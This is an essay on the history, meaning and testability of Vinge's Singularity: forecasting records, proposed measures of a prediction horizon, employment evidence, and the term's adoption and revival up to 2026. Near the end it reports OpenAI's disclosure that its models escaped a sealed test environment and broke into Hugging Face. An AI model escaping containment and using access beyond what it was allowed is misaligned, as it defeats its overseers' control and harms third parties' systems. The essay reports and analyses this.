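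If the Singularity is whatever lies beyond the observer's present view, then "nobody will reach it" is true by definition, like "tomorrow never comes". No observation could refute it, and we learn nothing from it about machines or minds. But Lorrey's horizon recedes only for people who keep advancing. For someone who refused every enhancement, the horizon would stay fixed, and superhuman minds would arrive at a definite point in her life. Lorrey partly admitted this, since he thought some people already found the Internet civilisation of 1998 incomprehensible.

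Vinge conceded that "horizon" usefully suggests continuing change, but he doubted that the same person would arrive on the other side. This doubt helps answer Lorrey's objection, because we can say that a person's horizon has moved only if we can follow that person from the old position to the new one, and Vinge thought this might be impossible.

The simplest way to test the claim is to keep the observer the same and ask whether unenhanced people, using the best methods available to them, can foresee events a given number of years ahead. That question means the same thing in every year, and its answer may change.

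The writer Tim Tyler argues in *Against The Singularity* that people will be able to predict further ahead as time passes, because they collect more data, build better models and use bigger computers, and these gains outweigh the growing complexity of what they are trying to predict. The point beyond which they can foresee nothing therefore keeps moving away and never arrives. He adds that different things become unpredictable at different distances, so no single date could mark that point. This second claim seems plainly right. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a thousand years ahead, but meteorologists cannot predict even a month ahead whether clouds will hide it. His first claim is empirical, and he offers no measurements to support it.

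### Markets and weather

In his post, Szabo also objected to defining the Singularity by its unpredictability. By that definition, he wrote, the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is most of the weather. Futurists have always been bad at predicting the future, so he questioned what was new about an unpredictable one.

A commenter replied that people know a great deal about both the stock market and global warming. Shares tend to rise over the long run, and extreme days are more common than a bell curve would suggest. Scientists who disagree about global warming differ by a few degrees, not thousands. Szabo had already told another reader that big changes of other kinds had regularly taken people by surprise. Few people in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution, and few in the 1440s imagined a society in which most people could read. He thought people could not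 know in advance when prediction would fail, whereas believers in the Singularity claimed to know.

This is a good objection to any definition that rests on unpredictability alone. It is weaker against Vinge's claim, because not knowing which outcome will occur is different from not knowing what the outcomes are. A person who buys shares doesn't know next year's price, but can reasonably estimate the probability of a 20 per cent fall from the record of many past years. Nobody has such a record for singularities. Szabo's historical examples are closer to what Vinge meant, and they suggest that the difference is one of degree and so should be measured.

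### A way to measure the prediction horizon

One possible test is to measure whether the prediction horizon shrinks as AI advances. The prediction horizon here is the lead time at which forecasts stop scoring better than a simple baseline. This test is new to this report, and neither Vinge nor his critics proposed it.

The Brier score comes from meteorology and is named after Glenn Brier, who introduced it in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the probability a forecaster gives an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and the average over many questions measures her skill.

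Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions about the same year, such as whether a certain disease will have a vaccine. She answers them ten years, three years and one year ahead. Three of the ten events happen. For simplicity, she gives one probability to each of those three and another to each of the other seven.

| Forecast made | Probability for the three that happened | Probability for the seven that did not | Average Brier score |
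|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead | 70% | 20% | 0.055 |
| 3 years ahead | 40% | 25% | 0.152 |
| 10 years ahead | 20% | 35% | 0.278 |
| Baseline | 30% | 30% | 0.210 |

The baseline is someone who knows only that about 30 per cent of such events usually happen and gives that answer every time. The forecaster beats him at one year and at three, but not at ten, so her prediction horizon is between three and ten years. If forecasters answered similar questions every year, and the point where they stopped beating the baseline moved from seven years to four and then to two, the horizon would be shrinking. If the horizon grew instead, Tyler would be right.

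This makes Vinge's mild claim falsifiable. If superhuman minds arrived and unenhanced forecasters still beat the baseline as far ahead as before, progress would not have become less foreseeable in any sense that matters to forecasters.

The test has several weaknesses. Checking whether people can forecast ten years ahead takes ten years, and by then the answer may be out of date. A quicker version would look for a steady decline in the scores of one-year forecasts. A shrinking horizon could also have another cause, such as a war. The questions also have to stay about equally hard, which is difficult to arrange when the world changes between sets.

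The most serious weakness is that forecasters can only answer questions that somebody has thought of. They might do well on a hundred questions about vaccines and elections but miss the development that mattered most. An answer like "none of these" would help a little. For example, forecasters could list the ten technologies most likely to dominate the news in 2035 and estimate the probability that the dominant one will not be on the list.

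Researchers already have rough measurements of how far ahead some subjects can be predicted. Weather forecasts beat a baseline of the usual weather for the time of year out to roughly ten days. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet found that useful forecasts had gained about one day of lead time per decade. AI has continued this progress, and in 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its model GenCast beat the leading conventional system on nearly all the measures it tested, up to 15 days ahead. In politics the horizon seems to have been a few years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of experts' forecasts over two decades and found that their accuracy fell towards chance at about five years.

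AI systems are also getting better at answering such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the accuracy of predictions, runs a test called ForecastBench. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accuracy, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model had 0.101 (lower scores are better). A straight-line projection showed the models catching up around the end of 2026. So AI may extend the horizon by improving forecasts while also shortening it by speeding up events. Nobody has asked the same kind of questions for long enough to show which effect is larger.

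### What happened to forecasts about AI

Forecasts of AI have a long and mostly poor record. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century failed too. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts did not do noticeably better than non-experts.

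In recent years, forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model at the time scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022 and just over 50 per cent by 2025. The best model reached 50 per cent in June 2022.

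The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in a tournament it had held that year. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. On that question the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the specialists' is 0.84, where lower is better and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the specialists about 25 per cent.

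These forecasts were badly wrong, but they are weak evidence that the horizon is getting closer, because the errors were mostly in the same direction and a forecaster can correct for that. Anyone who had extended the recent trend would often have beaten the experts. METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete has held up well enough to be useful, though recent progress has been faster than the trend. Forecasters do seem slow to correct their errors. In 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had studied AI timelines for years, titled a post about her own predictions "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)".

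Predictions about the *use* of AI have often erred in the opposite direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that machines would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals were training more radiologists than ever. Radiologists do more than read scans, and hospitals, insurers and regulators have to agree to let a machine read them.

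On the widely watched forecasting website Metaculus, the median estimate for the first general AI system was about fifty years away in 2020, according to a 2025 review by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. By the end of 2024 it was 2031, and it stayed in the early 2030s through 2025.

A large revision provides some information, though it isn't the same as a failed forecast. If people use their evidence properly, their next revision should be as likely, on average, to push the date back as to bring it forward, because they would already have made any change they could predict. The forecast date moved about forty years earlier in the space of four years, which suggests that forecasters had either received a lot of surprising news or been too slow to take notice of earlier news.

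The date of 2031 is one year after Vinge's range ends, but the Metaculus question concerns a different event. To meet its criteria, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on a broad set of examination questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model Ferrari from instructions. A machine could do all of this without being superhuman, and a superhuman system that couldn't handle physical objects would fail the assembly task.

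### What Vinge told people to watch for

Vinge did not want people to rely on a date. In a 2005 talk to computer engineers, he warned against trusting any extrapolated trend or "single grand projection", even though he had used the hardware trend himself. He recommended working out several credible scenarios and watching for the symptoms of each. He had named some symptoms in 1993 and added others in 1998.

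A symptom is useful only if it is more likely in one scenario than in the others. Suppose a symptom has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the Singularity is near and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. Seeing it should raise the odds that the Singularity is near by a factor of only 1.5, so someone who started at 50 per cent would move to 60 per cent. If the symptom had only a 9 per cent chance of appearing when the Singularity isn't near, seeing it would raise the odds tenfold.

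Signs may also come too late. In "Signs of the Singularity", a later essay excerpted in Gizmodo, Vinge based the possibility of a hard takeoff partly on rapidly spreading malicious software, such as the Slammer worm. In January 2003, Slammer infected most vulnerable computers on the Internet within ten minutes. If superhuman intelligence spread at a similar speed, people might see no lasting unemployment or other social change beforehand.

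### Signs in software and hardware

Vinge thought the most telling sign would be a change in how people make software. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that machines would never match people. The analyst would cite Vinge's half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. In this account, every attempt to build a really large system failed, and the first famous example was the millennium bug, which many people had feared would stop computers on 1 January 2000.

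Vinge saw that disasters alone would prove little, since some would also happen on the way to the Singularity. He suggested watching programming methods. If programmers continued to specify every step, as engineers do, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began using non-deterministic, biological approaches to get results from powerful hardware, he thought the Singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems "in animal (or at least biological) terms". In 2005 he added that programming might come to resemble evolution, embryology or teaching, and that such software would waste far more computing power than the worst programs of the day.

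This sign has appeared more clearly than any of the others. In 2012, fourteen years after Vinge's comment, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of AI now uses neural networks. Developers train a network on examples, using enormous amounts of computing power, instead of writing out the steps by which it recognises a face or completes a sentence. They then study what it has learned. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic called one such study "On the Biology of a Large Language Model". Vinge also expected people to trust such systems with their lives, and the driverless taxis that carry passengers in several American cities rely on neural networks to see the road.

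It is less clear how much the sign proves. Vinge offered it as evidence that people would get past the limit on complexity, and they have done so for language and images. But the data centres that run the networks still depend on ordinary engineering, which fails in the same way as before. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights around the world. In October 2025 a fault in the system that automatically manages addresses at Amazon's cloud service took down thousands of websites and apps.

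Vinge realised that Murphy's Counterpoint is hard to test. He called his own statement of it "a bungle", since he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software. Without an agreed measure, people can call the Counterpoint confirmed or refuted depending on which one they choose. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that using ten times as much computing power to train a language model reduced its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, by only about 11 per cent. Epoch's index of AI ability has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year while the computing power behind it multiplied, which is roughly what the Counterpoint predicts. Yet the length of task that METR measures has doubled repeatedly over the same period, which contradicts the Counterpoint.

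Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would not happen, ranking it second in his 1998 list, behind only a very hard takeoff. His 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, imagines an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which software projects fail so completely that no amount of money can hide it. A bug in a fully automatic control system brings a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. As demand for better chips falls, research that depends on new computers stagnates, and only simple, regular hardware such as data storage continues to improve. People end up with superb entertainment and huge databases they cannot properly use, and by 2040 elderly nerds are wandering around their care homes asking where the Singularity is.

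Some of the hardware symptoms appeared. The clock speed of ordinary processors had risen rapidly for decades, but it levelled off in about 2004 because faster chips became too hot. Graphics chips, which repeat a simple circuit thousands of times, kept improving, much as Vinge had expected of simple structures, and unexpectedly proved ideal for training neural networks. Demand for them rose, rather than falling as Vinge had described. The annual revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, grew from 27 billion dollars to 130 billion in the two years to January 2025, although such a boom can end.

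In the talk Vinge also described what might happen if the Singularity never came. Civilisation might destroy itself in a nuclear war, settle into a long golden age, or go through repeated collapses and recoveries, which he thought much more plausible than the golden age. The Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, reports that his main concern was that humanity is running only one experiment, on Earth. Nobody can follow thousands of civilisations the way doctors follow thousands of people for decades to learn which habits are dangerous. He proposed self-sufficient settlements in space, partly to eventually provide other histories to learn from. No one will ever be able to say how often civilisations with the technology of 2026 go on to have a Singularity, because there is only one to observe.

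### Signs in research and the spread of ideas

Vinge described one sign of the Singularity in his 1998 reply to Anders Sandberg. If the Singularity was really developing, he wrote, the most effective research organisations would not suffer crippling shortages of the people who make growth faster. He presumably meant that machines would do more and more of these scientists' work.

Judging by pay, researchers were still extremely scarce in 2025. That July, *The New York Times* reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old AI researcher about $250 million over four years. Companies don't make such offers for work that a machine can do. But a shortage of top researchers doesn't necessarily limit research severely, and Anthropic's estimate that Claude led a quarter of its AI research by August 2026 suggests that machines may be starting to take over research in AI, the field where one would look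 for this first.

Another sign was that ideas would spread ever faster. Vinge wrote in 1993 that when he began his career an idea could take decades to reach the general public, and that the delay now seemed more like eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

People have adopted AI quickly. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that almost 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. The Internet had reached about 20 per cent two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer had reached about the same share after three. But ChatGPT had a large advantage because its users already had computers and Internet connections. The number of people using a product is also a poor measure of how fast ideas travel.

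Even a perfect measurement of the delay between a technology's invention and its adoption would do little to distinguish the approach of the Singularity from ordinary progress. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how 15 technologies spread through 166 countries over two centuries and found that newer ones generally arrived sooner after their invention. The delay was therefore shrinking long before anyone could have been close to building a superhuman mind.

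### Whether jobs are disappearing

Vinge's best-known sign of the Singularity is technological unemployment. In 1993 he expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs", until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. In 1998 he added that the unemployment had to be true and persistent, "not just job slots moving to new sectors". If a bank replaces a hundred clerks with software and ninety-five of them find other work within a year, the layoffs do not meet this condition.

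The strongest evidence in Vinge's favour comes from the employment of young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers of the same age in jobs more and less exposed to AI. They allowed for events that affected a whole firm. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs had seen no such fall. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people mostly used AI to replace work rather than to help with it.

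Other studies from the same year found almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. By the end of 2024 chatbots had had no measurable effect on either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 1 per cent. The workers reported saving roughly 3 per cent of their time. Yale's Budget Lab looked at the mix of jobs across the American economy in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared and found that it was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the Internet arrived. Part of the change had begun before ChatGPT.

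These results conflict less than they appear to. Firms that want fewer staff often stop hiring first, which hurts people looking for a first job but doesn't affect the pay of existing workers. The Danish estimates mainly cover people who already had jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 in a few occupations are also such a small part of the labour force that even a large fall in their employment would barely change the national mix of jobs. A study Anthropic published in March 2026 fits this explanation. It found no general rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but some evidence of slower hiring of young people.

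The cause of the fall is still disputed. American technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford team found that the pattern remained when they left out technology firms, which suggests that the cutbacks are not the whole explanation, but the timing makes it difficult to separate the two causes completely.

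On the evidence up to 2025, Vinge's sign had not appeared. About 81 per cent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had jobs, close to the highest share since 2001. The Stanford study's findings also differ from the pattern Vinge described, in which automation moves from simple jobs to difficult ones. AI seems to have affected beginners in skilled occupations before their seniors, and before many less skilled workers, such as care assistants.

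Even if lasting unemployment comes, people may disagree about what it means. Tyler points out that jobs demand very different levels of intelligence, so machines can take them over one by one without suddenly reaching a human level. A collection of narrow programs, none of which could design a better version of itself, might put a large part of the population out of work, so Vinge's sign could appear without a Singularity following it. Unemployment among the people who design AI would be stronger evidence, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to take over their work.

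## How the word was adopted, resisted and revived

On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the world was now in the singularity, although Vinge's signs had not settled whether it was. Many of the researchers most worried about superhuman machines had stopped using the word about ten years earlier, including some who had first used it in the small movement that took up Vinge's idea in the 1990s.

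### Believers and activists

The Extropians saw the Singularity as partly their own idea. Vinge and his critics argued about it on the Extropians' email list in 1998. When Hanson's discussion appeared in the group's online magazine, Chislenko (1998) announced that it was about "a very interesting extropian concept" and said people disagreed about everything to do with it, starting with the definition. He asked whether progress would reach infinite speed around 2030 or "just" outrun human comprehension. Vinge had denied that he meant infinite speed.

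Nick Bostrom came from similar circles. In the 1990s he joined the transhumanists, whom The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes as a "quasi-utopian movement" that expected technology to transform human biology as well as society.

In 1991 an Extropian called Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, defined a "Singularitarian" as anyone who believes the concept of a Singularity. The word later came to mean an activist who tries to bring one about, though a person can believe that a Singularity is coming without wanting to hasten it.

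Yudkowsky was an activist who mentioned, in his 1998 comment for Hanson, having T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", a date he called a target rather than a prediction. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity. He argued that superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is good and more likely to do it, so anyone unsure what the ultimate good is should help to create them. His argument assumes that moral questions have answers which any sufficiently clever mind would find and then care about. Yudkowsky admitted that if morality is arbitrary he could be "suicidally wrong", but he suggested that immortality might be worth the risk.

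### The institute and the university

According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to bring the Singularity closer. Within eight months he began to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent, and turned to the problem of how to build one that was. He has since called everything he wrote in or before 2002 "completely obsolete", which includes his comment for Hanson.

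The institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Singularity University opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley to prepare future leaders for accelerating change. In December 2012 the university acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations.

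In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI (2013) explained that it had done market research before choosing the name. Researchers in particular had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also recommended a general name because an organisation's work may change, as the institute's just had. It had given its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and its conference to Singularity University, to concentrate on research. A month later, MIRI (2013) described the change as a shift away from "movement-building".

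MIRI had to give up the name "Singularity Institute" under an agreement with another organisation, and advice from researchers mostly affected its choice of a new one. It did not cite the vagueness of "singularity" as a reason, and wrote that its staff and supporters naturally had positive associations with the old name. But in the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, one supporter welcomed the change because "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers strange first impressions.

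As a result, the organisation that studied superhuman minds gave up the name "Singularity" and a school devoted to accelerating change kept it, even though Vinge had called superhuman minds the essence of the Singularity.

### What researchers said instead

Researchers were changing their vocabulary at about the same time. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers could still call a major article "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". By 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon preferred Good's term, "intelligence explosion".

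Bostrom (2014) gave the fullest explanation for dropping the word in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that people had used "singularity" in many senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he wrote about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence instead. In 1998 he had only asked people to make clear which of three claims they meant.

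Yudkowsky gives similar reasons on his website. He writes that the term had a much narrower meaning when he founded the institute, but has since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and that his own kind of Singularity has little to do with Moore's law. "So forget the word," he writes, then describes machines that surpass human intelligence and improve themselves. His memory of a narrower meaning is doubtful. Two years before the institute opened, Bostrom already listed three meanings and Sandberg another three, and Yudkowsky's own definition differed from Vinge's.

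In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, a debate for the website io9, Dvorsky and Naam disagree about how soon superhuman machines might arrive but agree that the word is a problem. Naam objects that it implies infinity and that people use it as an answer to everything, telling anyone worried about illness, poverty or the climate that the Singularity will take care of it. Dvorsky says it is time to retire the term because it "describes what we don't know rather than what we do know". He first treats "singularity" as another name for an intelligence explosion but later defines it as a blind spot in people's predictions. This shift in meaning is probably a better argument for retiring the word than the one he gives.

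Even sympathetic writers disliked the word's suggestion of infinity. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* points out that if the whole Earth turned into uranium-235, a simple exponential could still describe the explosion.

The blog post *The Singularity* (2012) observes that the label "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, can prevent confusion between a machine with human-level abilities and a program that is very good at one narrow task, such as chess, although the post itself uses plain "AI". The label had been spreading among researchers for some years. Yudkowsky, for example, wrote a chapter in 2002 for a book that appeared in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. But a machine could be an AGI without being smarter than an ordinary person, so the term cannot replace "singularity" in Vinge's sense.

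People in Hanson's discussion had suggested substitutes for "Singularity". Broderick's "Spike" describes the shape of a graph, yet he explained the idea as a "barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies", which is about prediction. Vinge liked McCluskey's "transcendence", but its religious associations would have been a serious drawback. McCluskey also suggested "the transcension", but Sandberg was already using that word for the version of the Singularity he considered most dangerous, partly because people so easily saw it as destiny.

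The table compares the main alternatives.

| Term | What it names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | A machine with roughly the range of human abilities | Whether anything more intelligent follows |
| Superintelligence | A mind far more capable than any human | How it comes about, and how quickly |
| Intelligence explosion | Machines designing ever better machines | How long this takes and where it stops |
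| The Spike | A very steep rise in technology | Whether superhuman minds cause it |
| The transcendence | A passage beyond the human condition | How, when and how quickly it happens |

AISafety.info's *What are the differences between a singularity* reports that the AI alignment community, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend, no longer uses "singularity" much. None of the terms that researchers adopted instead refers to an unknowable future, so someone who predicts superintelligence and also thinks that nobody can foresee what follows has to make the second claim separately. The main benefit of the change is probably that listeners can accept one claim without the other.

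A new term can become vague too. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all of the research to AI doing most of it. By that definition the process began years ago, whereas many readers would take the phrase to mean a machine that rewrites itself. "Singularity" is also still in use. Transpolitica defines it as the anticipated creation of AGI, but then sets a much higher standard by requiring AIs that are "comprehensively more intelligent than humans".

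### The comparison with religion

Bostrom's word "millenarian" refers to the belief that a sudden transformation will soon bring a perfect age. Several of the 1998 commentators had made the same comparison. Brin placed the Singularity in a long tradition of hopes for a higher form of existence. He wrote that people had mostly expected to reach it through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline, but that over the last century some had begun to expect it from knowledge and skill. He called this "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, and the 1950s enthusiasts who promised nuclear energy too cheap to meter. He noticed that such hopes often come with contempt for contemporary society.

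Brin nevertheless thought a singularity very likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that humanity would be doomed unless it rapidly grew wiser. That danger is a good reason to want a wiser society, but it is not evidence that there will be one.

Max More thought the idea combined technological excitement with "Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and concluded that something so attractive deserved critical examination. Others treated the resemblance as a refutation. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke that it was "the rapture for nerds", referring to the event in which some Christians expect Jesus to take believers up to heaven.

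The joke seems fair when applied to Yudkowsky's 1998 comment, which calls the last stage of the Singularity the "Techno-Rapture". He also claims that if superintelligent minds exterminated someone, their reasons would be so good that the victim, if made equally intelligent, would agree with them. This resembles the belief that God has reasons for human suffering that people cannot understand. The religious comparison fits this kind of devotion much better than it fits Vinge's essay, which gives dates and discusses how the forecast might fail.

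Vinge took the psychological point seriously. In his reply to Brin, he wrote that he suspected he had come to the subject because he hoped logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He added that any thinker who denies having a bias is "at least self-deceiving". Yudkowsky's comment moved him strongly, and he thought his reaction should make him more careful. He observed that many successful ideologies had called something both good and inevitable, and that this combination persuades people whether or not it is true. "But ... sometimes the combo assertion is true!" he wrote, and he recommended watching events unfold.

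Vinge's reply seems right. A patient who badly wants a new drug to work is a poor judge of whether it does, but it may still work. The Singularity's appeal is a reason to give less weight to how many people believe in it or how enthusiastic they are, but it has no bearing on whether chips will keep improving or whether each advance in AI makes the next one harder. The same caution applies to sceptics, since many people would find it comforting to think that nothing so disruptive could happen in their lifetime.

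### The "mental block"

Sandberg made a narrower complaint, which Broderick quoted in his comment. He said that many discussions ended when somebody declared that nobody could predict anything about the world after the Singularity, just as religious believers end an inquiry by saying that something is "the Will of God". He also thought this left many people feeling helpless, because they came to see the Singularity as all-powerful and inevitable.

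Hanson complained that Vinge's word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" that kept a great many intelligent people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point. He added that some of Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked anybody who tried, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers. Bostrom independently used the phrase "mental block" about people who made unpredictability part of the definition.

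Vinge answered, without rebuking anyone, that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds and thought it important to do so, whatever his intuition about unknowability. This defends his own conduct fairly well, since he had been describing such minds in essays and novels for years, but it doesn't give readers who take "unknowable" literally any reason to join in the speculation.

Neither Sandberg nor Hanson offered evidence of how common the block was, and their own discussion shows that it was far from universal. Their complaint differs from the general comparison with religion because it concerns what people do with the unpredictability claim, and it would be fair even if nobody found the Singularity appealing. It doesn't apply to someone who, like Bostrom, predicts superhuman minds and then tries to work out what they would do.

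### Altman's gentle singularity

In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "past the event horizon" and close to building digital superintelligence. He used Vinge's word for something much calmer than Vinge had described. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026 and robots to do tasks in the real world in 2027. In the 2030s, people would still love their families and swim in lakes. Wonders would become routine and then be taken for granted. He thought living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable".

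Altman mostly uses the word to mean speed. He describes feedback loops, such as robots that build more robots and data centres that help build other data centres, and he imagines researchers doing a decade's work in a year or even a month. He describes superintelligence as close but not yet here, so Vinge's Singularity has not happened. He says little to support the idea that the future is unknowable. He finds it hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but this is closer to Vinge's mild claim than to the strong one.

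He writes that exponential progress always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, "but it's one smooth curve". He is right, which makes "singularity" an odd name, since a smooth exponential curve has no special point. "Event horizon" fits his description better, since a traveller can cross one without noticing and can never return.

Readers disagreed about what Altman had claimed. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon*, took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, but Altman's claim was weaker. He called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was not the same as a system autonomously updating its own code.

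Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords* (2026) reads Altman as arguing that AI is "all upside". That is a little unfair, because he predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear and says that people must solve the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. But his promise of "intelligence too cheap to meter" is nearly identical to the slogan about nuclear power that Brin had listed among the failed hopes of techno-transcendentalism.

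### "In the singularity"

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a rival company, wrote on his social network, X, in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity". He was replying to a technology founder who had finished more personal coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. At the end of the month, AI agents were posting messages to one another on a new website called Moltbook, and Musk called this the very early stages of the singularity.

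In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk replied to a post about this and other recent advances with "We are in the Singularity". Faster programming is evidence of speed, and the break-in is evidence of skill and poor control, but neither shows that a superhuman mind exists. Musk did not say what would have counted against his claim.

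That month Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment." These remarks do not fit easily with his essay's description of progress as one smooth curve, on which no moment is more special than another. He could have meant that AI had passed some threshold since 2025, but in the remarks Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, he says only that superintelligence had seemed a distant dream ten years earlier and that he was now starting to think about what comes next.

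The critics who answered him used other definitions. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping from the test environment would be only one part of the singularity. The other would be AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". OpenAI had given the models their task and could still shut them down. Jackson's standard is independence from human control, which is different from superhuman ability. A computer virus with very little intelligence can spread undirected for years, while a brilliant machine might do only what people asked.

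In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) write that the term "has a precise meaning", although people have argued about it for thirty years. Their definition requires a machine that repeatedly improves itself and surpasses human intelligence, and they think present systems do neither. Developers fix a language model's internal settings before releasing it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face did not change as a result. People would have to start another training run to make it smarter.

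The settings are fixed, but this matters less than suggested, because the machine I. J. Good described could design a better machine without changing itself. A stronger objection is that people still start and direct the training.

Riemer and Peter also object to the idea of surpassing human intelligence, because people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. But Good's definition doesn't need a single scale. A runner who beats another at every distance from 100 metres to the marathon is the better runner, even if nobody can combine the distances into one score. Present systems fail this test by Riemer and Peter's own account, so the two are right that Altman's announcement was premature.

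People at the leading AI companies used both "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" in 2026. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put "a singularity story" in the title of *Import AI 458*, an issue of his newsletter. Clark (2026) writes that he feels vertigo when he looks at the graph of Epoch's capabilities index, and that AI is likely to improve much faster than people expect. Like Altman, he is writing mainly about speed. In September, two months after Altman announced the singularity, Clark joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others in a paper about an intelligence explosion, the possibility Good had raised in 1965.
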